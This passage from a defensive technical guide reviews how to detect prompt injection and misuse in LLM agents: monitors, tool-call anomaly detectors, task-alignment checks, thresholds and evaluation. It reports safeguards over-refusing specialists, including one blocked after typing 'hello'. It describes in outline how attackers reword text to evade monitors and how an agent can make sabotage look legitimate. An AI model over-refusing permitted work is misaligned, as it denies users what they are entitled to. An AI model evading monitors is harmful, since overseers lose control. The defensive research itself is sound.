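In their tests on decomposition, longer reasoning used far more tokens and raised the AUC only slightly or not at all. They compared four content prompts with versions that asked the model to reason step by step. With Qwen3.6, reasoning produced 38 to 113 times as many output tokens and slightly lowered the AUC. With Gemma 4, it raised the AUC by 0.01 to 0.04 but used at least 49 times as many tokens.

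A smaller monitor is cheaper to run but less accurate at detecting injection. The latest-action monitor's AUC fell from 0.98 with the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to 0.81 with the 2-billion-parameter one. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, which companies pay to use through an API, both reached 0.98.

### What the benchmark leaves out

All the injections use one style from the AgentDojo benchmark, a message written as if it came from the user, and tell the agent to switch to a different task. None gives the agent false information, such as an incorrect courier record, which would make a wrong refund look like a normal response.

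Much of the data is also artificial. The injection conversations begin with recorded AgentDojo runs, but Gemma 4 wrote everything after that, including the simulated tool results. Gemma 4 also wrote every agent message and tool result in the decomposition part. Claude Opus 5 marked where each decomposition window opened. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated this for 40 conversations and chose the same message in 27.

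Gemma's continuations of the injection conversations may have been easier for the monitors to detect than a real agent's behaviour. Pramod and colleagues accepted a harmful continuation only if the agent's first message named the attacker's target, such as an email recipient, or said it was following the planted instruction. They regenerated 426 conversations to meet this condition. A real agent might call the tool without announcing anything, which would leave the monitor with only the call to examine. Every conversation in the injection part also contains a planted instruction, so its false-positive rates don't describe ordinary traffic.

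The researchers also tried to hide attacks by rewording them. A model rewrote the agent's explanations and, in the injection cases, the planted text, but it had to leave the tool calls unchanged. It had five attempts at each conversation and was told after each one why the monitor had flagged it. Against the latest-action monitor at the 10% limit, it succeeded in none of 40 injection cases and one of 40 decomposition cases.

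This supports the idea that an action is hard to disguise with words, but a live attacker can also choose a different action. Pramod and colleagues cite SLEIGHT-Bench, in which the agent itself is the attacker and its actions are designed to look legitimate. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a monitor using Claude Opus 4.6 never caught 20 of the benchmark's 40 attacks in ten trials. An outsider who has to work through a planted review has less control than such an agent, so the shop's risk probably lies between the two results.

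### Learning the normal order of tool calls

A detector can also look for unusual actions without judging whether they are malicious. Like a traffic baseline, it learns from past use, but it records which tools an agent calls and what passes between them. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, developed such a detector at the National University of Singapore and the technology company Ant Group. One of their test agents reads a patient's symptoms and finds the right hospital departments. The detector learns its normal behaviour as follows:

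1. It collects past runs from a gateway's logs, with the input, output and order of every tool call.
2. It gives each tool a level according to when the agent uses it. Fetching the list of symptom keywords comes first, recommending departments second, and fetching a department's checklist third. The 18 departments share a level because the agent can consult them in any order.
3. It cuts each run into short units that pass through the levels once. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety produces one unit that ends in orthopaedics and another that ends in psychiatry.
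4. A language model turns similar units into a rule, for example that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

When a new run arrives, software checks whether each unit's sequence has occurred before. If it has, a language model checks whether the values fit the rule. At the shop, a refund with no order lookup before it would fail the sequence check. Looking up one order and refunding another would pass that check but should break the rule.

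The second test agent handles purchasing for a car manufacturer. It finds the division responsible for an item, checks the budget and submits the request. Each scenario has 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half the abnormal runs contain new and malicious sequences, and the rest follow a familiar order but have the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

Liu and colleagues compared TraceAegis with the same language models working alone. They don't report false-positive rates, but their precision and accuracy figures imply 300 normal test runs per scenario and the rates in the last column:

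| Scenario | Detector | Abnormal runs found | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | DeepSeek-V3 alone | 78% | 5% |
| Clinic | TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 3% |
| Clinic | GPT-OSS-120B alone | 78% | 2% |
| Clinic | TraceAegis with GPT-OSS-120B | 97% | 8% |
| Purchasing | DeepSeek-V3 alone | 76% | 4% |
| Purchasing | TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | 93% | 7% |
| Purchasing | GPT-OSS-120B alone | 49% | 2% |
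| Purchasing | TraceAegis with GPT-OSS-120B | 93% | 6% |

TraceAegis found many more abnormal runs, but in three of the four comparisons it also raised more false alarms. Its results depended heavily on the model it used. With the smaller Gemma 3 27B, it appears from the figures to have flagged about 36% of normal clinic runs. In the purchasing scenario, it found every abnormal run with a new sequence, whichever model it used, but even with the best models it missed 20 of the 150 abnormal runs with a familiar sequence.

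Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities. Company staff planted text that changed the agent's behaviour, for instance by making it write its report before it had checked the running code. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such changes. The test doesn't show how often TraceAegis would interrupt the agent's normal work.

Liu and colleagues report no running cost or delay. The order check needs only ordinary software, while the rule check needs a language model. An operator also has to keep the rules up to date, because the detector mistakes a legitimate new sequence for an attack until it has learned it. Both test agents follow a nearly fixed workflow, as a returns desk does, but a general-purpose agent would constantly produce new sequences. The method also never discards a sequence it has learned, so an attack in the training logs would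 continue to count as normal.

### Why the content of a call matters

Privacy rules may lead an operator to log only the names of the tools and the size of their responses. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, tested what an operator would lose by doing this. The study covers agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Its main dataset has 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker altered tool inputs or outputs.

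A detector given only the tool names, the response lengths and a short hash of the arguments had an AUC of 0.64. Adding the text of the arguments and responses raised this to 0.89, and a simpler kind of classifier reached 0.975 with the same text. These attacks mostly changed the content that passed through the tools rather than which tools the agent called.

The higher figures may be too favourable. Eight models produced the normal sessions, but all the attacks targeted one model, so a detector could partly have learned to recognise that model's usual behaviour. Zavrak removed a different shortcut by testing on tasks that were not in the training data. Without this precaution, the AUC of the detector that had no access to content rose from 0.64 to 0.90, because it could memorise which tools belonged to which task.

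Zavrak's detector classifies a session only after it ends, so it suits investigating attacks rather than blocking them. It processes the text with a small embedding model and doesn't need a language model to classify the session, so it should take little compute to run. False alarms can be a serious problem for detectors of this kind. Zavrak cites an earlier one, trained on 35,000 synthetic records of agent activity, that flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

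### Comparing each call with the user's request

A task-alignment check tests whether each tool call serves the user's request. Past runs can show that refunds are common, for example, but not whether a particular customer wanted one. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a user asking a cooking assistant for recipes. Searching for a vegetarian dinner serves that request, but opening the user's medical records doesn't. The paper recommends judging single actions as well as the whole run, because an agent can misuse one tool while staying on task overall.

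*PlanGuard* (2026) makes the comparison fairly mechanical. A separate planning model sees the user's instruction and the list of tools, but no fetched text, and writes down the calls it expects. When the agent proposes a call, the software compares it with the list:

- If the tool and its arguments match, the call goes ahead.
- If the tool isn't on the list, the software blocks the call.
- If the tool matches but the arguments differ, a language model decides whether the difference matters. "Last_week" and "lastweek" mean the same thing, but two different email addresses do not.

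A tool call's arguments need their own check because an attacker may not have to change which tool is called. If a customer asks the assistant to email a receipt to her accountant, a planted instruction can change only the address. *AgentVisor* (2026) therefore checks, in order, whether the operator's policy permits the tool, whether the purpose of the call fits the request, and whether the arguments match the people or things the user named.

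Uncompromised agents often take steps the user didn't mention. To answer "where is my lamp?", the assistant may have to look up the customer's account, then the order, then the courier's record. A strict check would flag some of these steps. The checking prompt in *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) accepts steps that gather information for the task and rejects a tool only if it is completely unrelated. When an agent departs from its plan, *DRIFT* (2025) asks a model whether the change still serves the original request. Both approaches should reduce false alarms, but they also make harmful calls easier to get past the check, since a call only has to look loosely relevant.

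Other checks compare the agent with a second run. *AttriGuard* (2026) tells its judging model to allow any action that resembles one taken by a "shadow" agent, even if the action makes no sense for the task. This avoids arguments about what counts as relevant, but an attack that fooled both agents would pass. Pramod and colleagues describe MELON, which runs each step again with the user's request hidden. If the agent makes the same call, something other than the request probably caused it.

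In *LlamaFirewall* (2025), Meta evaluates its own AlignmentCheck, an experimental part of its open-source toolkit. AlignmentCheck detected over 80% of attacks in Meta's own test, with a false-positive rate below 4%. On AgentDojo, it reduced the share of successful attacks from 18% to 3%. These results required large models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick. On a service with mostly honest users, a false-positive rate just under 4% would still mean that most alarms were false.

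The amount of computation depends on how often a language model is used to check the agent. PlanGuard needs one planning call for each request and another model call only when arguments differ. AlignmentCheck reads the agent's entire record of actions, so its computation grows with the length of the task, as it does for the Oxford monitors. MELON runs the agent again at every step, which roughly doubles the computation.

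Like CaMeL, all these checks treat the user's request as legitimate, so authorisation at the tool is still needed to stop a dishonest customer from getting a refund. The checks also have little to compare the agent's actions against when a user tells it to do whatever an email says.

### What a gateway can see

A gateway can run these checks only on the traffic that passes through it. An agent has one connection to its model and others to its tools, and a company may monitor either or both.

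| Gateway carries | It can read | It cannot read | Suitable checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only model traffic | The user's messages, system prompt, tool definitions, proposed calls, replies, and tool results once the agent sends them to the model | Whether a tool ran as proposed; calls that bypass the model | Task alignment; monitoring of proposed actions |
| Only tool traffic | Tool names, arguments, results and the order of calls | The user's request, system prompt, rejected proposals and final reply | Order of calls; unusual arguments; fixed limits |
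| Both | The request, the proposed call, the executed call, its result and the reply | Actions that use neither connection, such as changes to local files | All of these, plus comparisons between the two connections |

A gateway on the model's side can stop an injected refund by holding back the model's response, so that the shop's software never receives the proposed call. The gateway receives a tool's result only when the agent includes it in the next request, and if the agent's software shortens the result, the gateway receives only the shortened version. It would also miss a refund made by someone who had stolen the tool's password, because no model would have proposed it.

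On the tools' side, the gateway is the last place to block a call before it takes effect. Liu and colleagues designed TraceAegis to work there because companies often can't obtain an agent's prompts or reasoning. But a refund for order 4417 looks the same at the gateway whether the customer requested it or text in a product review prompted it. Each call also needs a session number. Without one, the gateway would mix the calls for all the customers the assistant is serving at that moment, and the order of the calls would mean little.

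If the shop logs both kinds of traffic, it can match each executed call to the one the model proposed. An executed refund with no matching proposal suggests stolen credentials or a software fault. If the arguments differ, something altered them between proposal and execution. For this matching to work, the shop's software has to attach the same session and call numbers to both connections. The combined log will hold nearly everything that customers write and the tools return.

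## Setting thresholds and choosing the response

A detector usually produces a score, whether it analyses messages, traffic or tool calls. The operator has to decide what score should trigger a response and what that response should be. Both decisions depend on how rare attacks are, because even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when nearly every caller is honest.

### Why most alarms are false

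Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day and 100 of them are attacks. A detector with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 95 of the attacks, but also 9,999 of the 999,900 benign requests. Only 0.9% of its alarms are real. In general, if π is the share of requests that are attacks, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real (the precision) is

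π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

With the same recall and different false-positive rates, the day looks like this:

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

Raising recall to 100% would add only five true alarms a day, whereas halving a 1% false-positive rate would remove about 5,000 false ones. In practice, a stricter threshold lowers recall, so the results in the bottom rows of the table are harder to achieve than they appear.

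*PreAct-Bench* (2026) calls the mistake of ignoring how rare attacks are the base-rate fallacy, and reports precision on the assumption that 8% of cases are malicious. At that rate, 89% of this detector's alarms would be real, so an operator needs a rough estimate of its own attack rate to interpret a published precision. F1, which combines precision and recall, also depends on the attack rate. The detector's F1 would be 0.97 on a test with equal numbers of attacks and benign requests, but 0.02 on the service's traffic. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 for this reason.

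### The rates that published detectors reach

Most published results belong near the top of the table. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 5.7% and describes the loss as acceptable for most applications. *CT0* (2026), which presents a model for security work, reports 14.8% on harmless requests that resemble attacks. The Oxford monitors allowed 10%. Anthropic's production system for weapons-related content is an exception. It refused 0.05% of queries, which is still 500 refusals per million.

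Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, measured what remains of recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. The team, from eBay, tested four detectors on 47,611 examples from public benchmarks:

| Detector | Attacks found at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Jev, a commercial model trained to return reliable probabilities | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.5, prompted to estimate the probability of an attack | 8.4% |
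| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 1.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller version | 0.9% |

On the service with 100 attacks a day, Jev would find 12 or 13 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The benchmarks contain many disguised attacks and deliberately confusing benign texts, so a detector might do better on ordinary traffic. Lan and colleagues conclude that none of the four detectors was fit to block requests by itself on this mixture.

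Published thresholds can also be hard to reproduce. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) chooses its thresholds on the same benign data it uses for evaluation, and notes that this favours the detectors because an operator has to choose in advance. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained one detector five times, changing only the random starting point, and the threshold that worked best on the validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. An operator therefore has to set the threshold again whenever the detector changes, even for what its maker calls a routine update.

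### Choosing a threshold

One way to choose a response is to compare the losses from the possible mistakes. As an illustration, Lan and colleagues assign a loss of 1 to blocking a benign request, 100 to missing an attack and 0.5 to a review. If a request has a probability *p* of being an attack, the average loss is 100*p* for allowing it and 1 − *p* for blocking it. Reviewing it has a loss of 0.5 if the reviewer never makes mistakes. The average loss is therefore lowest when the service allows requests with *p* below 0.5%, blocks those with *p* above 50% and reviews everything in between.

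The detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate raises 10,094 alarms a day, each with a 0.9% chance of pointing to a real attack. Alarms this uncertain should go to review, but at two minutes each, they would occupy 42 people full-time.

A shop with two reviewers has to set its threshold according to how many cases they can review. If they can handle 200 a day, the shop can choose the score that about 200 requests a day exceeded in recent traffic. This sets the workload but doesn't show how many attacks score below the threshold.

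### Adding up a caller's flags

The shop can get much more from a weak detector by waiting for several flags from the same caller. Suppose the detector flags 1% of benign requests and only 50% of attack requests. If flags are independent, the chance that a caller who sends *n* requests collects at least *k* flags is

Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(*n*, *i*) *q*ⁱ (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where *q* is the chance that the detector flags one request and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* requests from *n*. Take 50,000 callers who each send 20 requests, including five attackers who send nothing but attacks:

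| Flags required in 20 requests | Attackers caught | Benign callers caught | Benign callers caught, number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.99% | 18.2% | 9,104 |
| 2 | Over 99.99% | 1.7% | 843 |
| 3 | 99.98% | 0.10% | 50 |
| 4 | 99.87% | 0.004% | 2 |

With a threshold of three flags, about one alarm in 11 is real, compared with one in 200 if the shop investigated every flag. The number of flags still matters after a caller reaches the threshold. About 48 of the 50 benign callers who reach it have exactly three flags, while an attacker has ten on average. The shop might slow down callers with three flags and suspend only those with six or more.

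The rule needs a fixed window because a benign caller who sends 200 requests has a 32% chance of collecting three flags. A counter that never resets would eventually catch the shop's most frequent customers. An attacker can also make detection less likely by mixing attacks with benign requests. If only four of the 20 requests are attacks, the chance of three flags falls to 37%. The rule can't catch an attacker who succeeds with the first or second request.

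### Callers whom the detector flags repeatedly

A user's flags are rarely independent, because people keep writing about the same subjects. A security researcher asks about attacks every day, and a doctor may often ask about fatal doses. In Shire and Kim's tests, a detector with an F1 above 0.98 flagged about a third of the benign prompts on security-related subjects. A person who writes only such prompts has a 98% chance of getting at least three flags in 20 prompts, almost the same chance as an attacker.

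If 1,000 of the 50,000 callers are like this, the rule catches about 980 of them instead of one. Requiring five flags would still catch about 850. The average false-positive rate could hide the problem, because it would still be 1% if the detector flagged everyone else 0.34% of the time. Shire and Kim chose their prompts to provoke false alarms, so real specialists may fare better, but Claude Fable 5's safeguards also seem to have affected some users far more than average. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* contrasts the figure in its title with a report from Mike Famulare, who works on disease modelling. He said the safeguards switched him to another model at the start of essentially every session, once after he had typed only "hello!". According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI saw nearly 100% refusals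 on biology and cybersecurity questions.

Because each request repeats the conversation, a detector may flag the same old sentence again with every new message. The shop should count these repeats as one flag and record which part of the request caused it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company's checks cover files, search results and connected services, so text the user never typed can trigger them. If one poisoned review causes flags in three customers' conversations, those flags are evidence against the review rather than the customers.

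A provider can verify specialists' identities instead of guessing which users are legitimate. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lets security professionals keep capabilities that its automated monitors might otherwise restrict. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, individuals verify their identity, companies can apply for whole teams, and OpenAI plans to move most checks from accounts to single requests. That change would keep flagged requests from counting against a specialist's account, but OpenAI would lose some of the evidence it gets from combining flags.

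### Cheap checks first

Staged detection sends all traffic through a cheap check and passes only part of it to an expensive one. If the cheap check costs *c*₁ per request, the expensive one costs *c*₂, and a share *e* goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂.

Cunningham and colleagues first tried this with two language-model classifiers. The smaller used about a third as much compute as the larger and passed about 10% of exchanges to it, so the system used on average 0.33 + 0.10, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the larger one on everything. The smaller classifier accounted for most of that. They then replaced it with a probe, which uses almost no compute. The probe passed on 5.5% of exchanges, which cut the system's compute to about an eighth of what the two-classifier version used.

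Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* tested the final system on a month of production traffic in a shadow deployment, which records what a detector would have done without letting it act. In a million exchanges, about 55,000 would go to the second stage and 500 would end in a refusal. More than 99% of the exchanges that the probe flagged would therefore have continued normally. The paper puts the extra computing at about 1% of what running Claude Opus 4 requires, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

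Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because its flags lead only to another check. Its misses are more serious because the second stage never receives those exchanges. Some systems address this with two thresholds. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a probe that decides cases with very high or very low scores and sends those in between to a language model. Widening the middle band requires more language model calls but leaves fewer decisions to the probe.

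Sending uncertain requests to a stronger model works only if the cheaper detector has low confidence when it is wrong. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compares a classifier that costs $2.77 per million requests with one that costs $13.54. On familiar attacks the two performed almost equally well, and in a staged system the cheaper stage handled 80% of the traffic on its own. But the cheaper classifier labelled many unfamiliar attacks as benign with high confidence. Sending 20% of that traffic to a stronger model raised F1 only from 0.435 to 0.573, because most of the mistakes were in the other 80%.

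Lan and colleagues found the same weakness. The larger Prompt Guard 2 gave the attacks it missed an average attack probability of 1%. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, each of their staged systems had to send over 91.8% of inputs to GPT-5.5, with an average delay of nearly four seconds. The systems still blocked 41% to 46% of benign inputs, because the researchers had set GPT-5.5's threshold to avoid misses even if that meant blocking many benign inputs. Attacks made up 88% of this test, so the share sent for review doesn't predict what a shop would see. The result does show that adding a second stage can't fix a system if the reviewing model often misclassifies benign requests.

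In *CT0*, the second stage also added little. The first stage took 8 milliseconds and sent about 34% of inputs to a slower model. Together, the two stages found 94.4% of harmful requests and flagged 14.8% of benign ones. The first stage alone, with a lower threshold, found 95.5% and flagged 16.2%. The test had only 210 benign requests, so the second stage avoided just three false alarms. A buyer should therefore ask for both sets of figures before paying for it.

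### Matching the response to the evidence

OWASP recommends choosing a response by the certainty of the detection, the type of threat and the possible harm. At the shop, the choices could be:

| Response | Evidence needed | How fast it must act | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | Weak, or the assistant has already refused | No hurry | A real attack continues |
| Slow the caller down | Several weak flags | Within minutes | Honest heavy users wait |
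| Remove tools | Moderate, where a tool could do damage | Before the next tool call | The customer can chat but can't get a refund |
| Ask for confirmation | An action that doesn't clearly match the request | Before the action runs | Customers get used to clicking "yes" |
| Block the request | Strong evidence in that request | Before the reply or action goes out | An honest customer gets no answer |
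| Suspend the account | Strong evidence from several requests | Minutes to hours | An innocent person may lose all access |
| Send to a person | Uncertain evidence and a costly mistake either way | Minutes to hours, with the action on hold | Staff time and delay |

When the assistant has refused, logging the conversation is often enough. Pramod and colleagues found that monitors flag many such conversations, and if a reviewer had to stop checking a pending refund to look at each one, the monitor would make the shop less safe.

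Rate limiting works well against attacks that need many attempts. OWASP calculates that an attack needing 10,000 requests takes about seven days at one request a minute, which leaves time to investigate. At the same rate, an attack that needs 11 attempts takes 11 minutes, so the limit hardly affects it.

Whether other responses work depends on who is attacking. If a planted review asks for a refund, the customer can reject it when the assistant asks for confirmation, but a customer who invented the warehouse's approval will confirm the refund. Suspension works against the dishonest customer but not against the planted review.

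An injected action may run within seconds of the first sign of trouble, so a person usually can't intervene unless the software holds the action. The shop can hold a refund for an hour because an honest customer will hardly notice, but it can't hold every chat reply that long. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a milder delay for suspected misuse, in which the user sees nothing until an extra check has finished. According to OpenAI's help pages, many risky-looking requests in a short time can temporarily trigger these checks on every request from the account, including those about other subjects.

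A provider can also answer with a weaker model instead of refusing. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes sending flagged biology requests to Opus 5, which is less capable in that field. This harms an honest user less than a refusal would, although the user still gets worse results on work that needs the stronger model.

Blocking one response may not be enough to stop an agent, because it can continue with its next step. OWASP advises stopping the session, withdrawing credentials or disabling tools from outside the agent, so that containment doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation. The operator also needs a rule for alarms that nobody can resolve in time. For its internal training and evaluations, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't rule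 that out within another 30 minutes, they have to pause the training or evaluation. A pause after an hour would be too late to stop a refund, but it can limit what an agent does next.

### Wrongly blocked customers

The harm from a false alarm depends on how much the response blocks. Blocking one message may lose the shop a sale, while blocking its API account can switch off the assistant for everyone. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a whole organisation can temporarily lose access because of suspicious activity. If the organisation sends a separate identifier for each end user, OpenAI can restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. This gives the shop another reason to send a hashed customer number with each request.

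Even a block on one user can be hard to reverse. The cybersecurity restriction normally ends after seven days, and support can lift it earlier. But OpenAI says it cannot unblock an individual identifier after a high-confidence violation under its general safety checks, which currently concern biology and chemistry. A false alarm under these checks could permanently exclude an honest customer, so a company that blocks accounts itself should make sure it can reverse blocks before automating them.

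The shop's software also has to recognise when the provider blocks a request. When one of Anthropic's classifiers stops a request, the API returns the usual success code, with "refusal" as the stop reason, according to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*. A program that checks only the code could show the customer an empty reply.

Appeals let people correct mistaken bans, but they are a poor measure of how common those mistakes are. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and granted 42,000. About 11% of appeals succeeded, up from 3% in the previous six months, when 1,700 of 52,000 succeeded. These figures can't give a detector's false-positive rate, because the bans also cover reasons such as unsupported locations and many people who are wrongly banned may never appeal. Still, a rise in the share of successful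 appeals is a good reason to review a threshold.

To appeal a block, users need to know that it happened and how to challenge it. Banned Claude users can still log in to reach the appeal form (Anthropic, *Safeguards warnings and appeals*). When users report a mistaken block on a single request, OpenAI asks for the time, the model and the request number (*Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*). The shop could show a short reference number with each refusal, so that staff can find the log entry without asking the customer to repeat everything.

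### What a block tells an attacker

An attacker also learns from every visible block that an attempt failed, and can keep trying variants from the same account if blocks have no consequences for it. If a detector stops 95% of variants and the attempts are independent, the attacker needs 20 attempts on average to get one through. If the shop suspends an account at its third flag, the chance of success per account is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, so the attacker needs about seven accounts on average.

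Hiding the response makes it harder for attackers to learn from, but honest users can't appeal against something they can't see. Anthropic made the invisible safeguards in Claude Fable 5 visible after users objected to them. Its developer account warned that visible safeguards would be easier to work around and that keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a time. The statement appears in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*.

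The shop can tell a customer that the assistant can't issue a refund in the chat without explaining why. If the assistant also links to the returns form, an honest customer still has a way to get the money. An attacker learns that the attempt failed, but not whether the cause was a phrase in the message, the number of earlier attempts or the missing warehouse record.

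## Testing whether the detection works

A company can set sensible thresholds only if it knows its detector's recall and false-positive rate on its own traffic. Published figures are a poor guide, because the test attacks often resemble the detector's training data. A better test uses kinds of attack that are missing from that data, along with harmless messages that are easy to mistake for attacks. It also includes time for skilled people to try to get past the detector.

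### How a random split inflates scores

Suppose a vendor takes 50 attacks from the internet and has a language model write 20 versions of each, for a total of 1,000. It adds 1,000 business emails as benign examples, shuffles everything, trains a detector on 80% and tests it on the rest. On average, 15 of the 19 other versions of each test attack are in the training data, so the detector can score well by recognising rewordings of attacks it was trained on. It could also score well just by checking for greetings and signatures, which the emails have and the attacks don't, but that wouldn't help it classify customers' chat messages, which resemble neither the emails nor the attacks.

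The vendor can solve part of this by keeping all versions of an attack on the same side of the split, as Shire and Kim did in their benchmark. But the emails would still look different from the attacks, so the vendor also has to test on sources it left out of training.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared two ways of testing attack detectors on 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 texts. Most of the datasets contained only attacks or only benign text. With a random split, linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin instead trained the probes on 17 datasets and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset, the AUC fell to 0.912. With three other models, it fell by 0.08 to 0.165.

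Some of this drop may come from pooling the scores of separately trained probes, whose scales can differ. But accuracy also fell on individual datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy when training included the same source | Accuracy when training left it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron | Ordinary business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and benign prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
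| Qualifire | Attacks and benign prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Safeguard | Attacks and benign prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

All the Enron emails are harmless, so any that the detector flagged were false positives. The false-positive rate on them rose from about 1% to 17%. Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset a text came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. A detector could easily use the same clues. Seven standard methods for discouraging such shortcuts did not close the gap. Fomin works for the security vendor Zenity, but the results don't favour a Zenity product.

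*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tried to improve probes by adding a suffix that gives the model a classification task. This raised the AUC on two held-out datasets from about 0.80 to 0.90 with Llama, but the gains with Qwen were much smaller.

### Unfamiliar attacks in unfamiliar text

Leaving a test's attacks out of the training data isn't enough to make the test reliable if the text around them stays the same. *Passing the Test You Trained On* compared 15 detectors, each at a false-positive rate of 1%. PIGuard, Li and Liu's classifier, caught 95.1% of the attacks from BIPIA, more than any other detector, but only 2.1% of those from AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. These contained none of the test's attack sentences, but they did contain the same kinds of emails and tables around the attacks. In 2025, Mozilla.ai had relied on BIPIA tasks when it concluded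 that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively.

Training on an attack's wording also helped little when the attack appeared in a new place. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attacks from another benchmark, InjecAgent, as short prompts. *Passing the Test You Trained On* put all 62 into product names that a simulated shop assistant looked up. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the cases with attacks from its training data and 55.8% of the others. Horizon-Labs' detector did best in both agent tests. Its training data had no known overlap with the attacks in those tests, but it did include instructions planted in documents and tool results. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor what kind of text its detector was trained on, as well as how many attacks.

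*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) shows that injections that wait for a trigger were harder to detect inside ordinary documents. Its detector had an AUC of 0.9999 on the bare attacks and 0.977 on attacks inside documents, where it found 88% of them at a false-positive rate of 4.7%. Even in this test, the held-out attacks had new wordings but no new goals.

Some detectors do well on attack families they weren't trained on. Nayan and colleagues left four methods for extracting system prompts out of AdvGuard's training, one at a time, and it still found 99.98% of the left-out attacks on average, with no false alarms. AdvGuard did worse in their main test, so this test was probably easier. All four methods also have the same goal, and the benign test prompts came from the same pool as the training ones.

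### Harmless messages and the shop's own traffic

Even if a vendor has trained its detector on difficult harmless messages, the detector may still be unreliable in use. Shire and Kim added such messages to the training data, which almost eliminated false alarms on test messages prepared in a similar way but helped much less with security-related prompts from public sources. On those prompts, none of their trained detectors achieved both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% at any threshold. The shop should therefore take its difficult cases from its own logs, such as a customer who rewords a refused question six times or pastes in an angry email thread.

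The test should also score difficult and ordinary messages separately, because the average score depends on the mix of the two. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* does this by adding a separate test with ordinary benign prompts.

Testing a detector on ordinary prose is a poor guide to how it will perform on the text an agent reads. ProtectAI's second classifier flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of harmless tool results from AgentDojo. Since one flag can stop a task, the classifier would have interrupted 69.1% of the tasks. PIGuard gave its highest score to a tool result that contained only a notice that a password had been updated.

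The shop can produce its own test cases with the method from *Passing the Test You Trained On*:

1. It runs the correct tool calls for a set of typical tasks on a copy of its database that contains no attacks. Every result is harmless.
2. It plants an attack in one field, such as a product review, and runs the same calls again.
3. It labels every result that changed as an attack and every other result as benign.

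The shop then has to compare detectors at the same low false-positive rate. It can set the threshold on one week of traffic and measure the errors on the next. According to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), the Gate AI evaluation uses a fixed threshold, removes duplicates that appear in several datasets, and leaves out whole datasets to see whether the threshold still works on new ones. The shop should also record whether each alarm came before the refund went out.

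Small changes to a detector's setup can make earlier test results useless. The Sheltron detector accepts a label for a text's source. On harmless results from a customer-service benchmark, its false-positive rate was 85.6% with the label "other" and 4.4% with the label for tool results. Fomin tried four ways of asking a language model to look for indirect injections, and recall ranged from 11% to 93%. Fomin's probes found 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks with Llama's activations, but none with those of a small Qwen model.

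The shop should repeat the test after any change to the assistant's model, its system prompt, the format of its tool results or the detector. Even if the detector stays the same, a new model or system prompt can change which attacks work and what a normal reply looks like.

### Attackers who adapt

Suppose a detector catches 299 of 300 attacks on a fixed list, a recall of 99.7%. An attacker who finds the one it misses can send it every time, and the detector's recall on that attacker's requests will be close to zero. The people who wrote the listed attacks also knew nothing about this detector, whereas a real attacker can learn from each blocked request.

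In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers for most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero.

Some evaluators now test defenders against attackers that adapt. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li use 21 scenarios in which a language model attacks, reads the defender's response and changes its approach for the next round. Only 0% to 1% of attacks succeeded in the first round, so the defenders would have looked almost perfect in a single-round benchmark.

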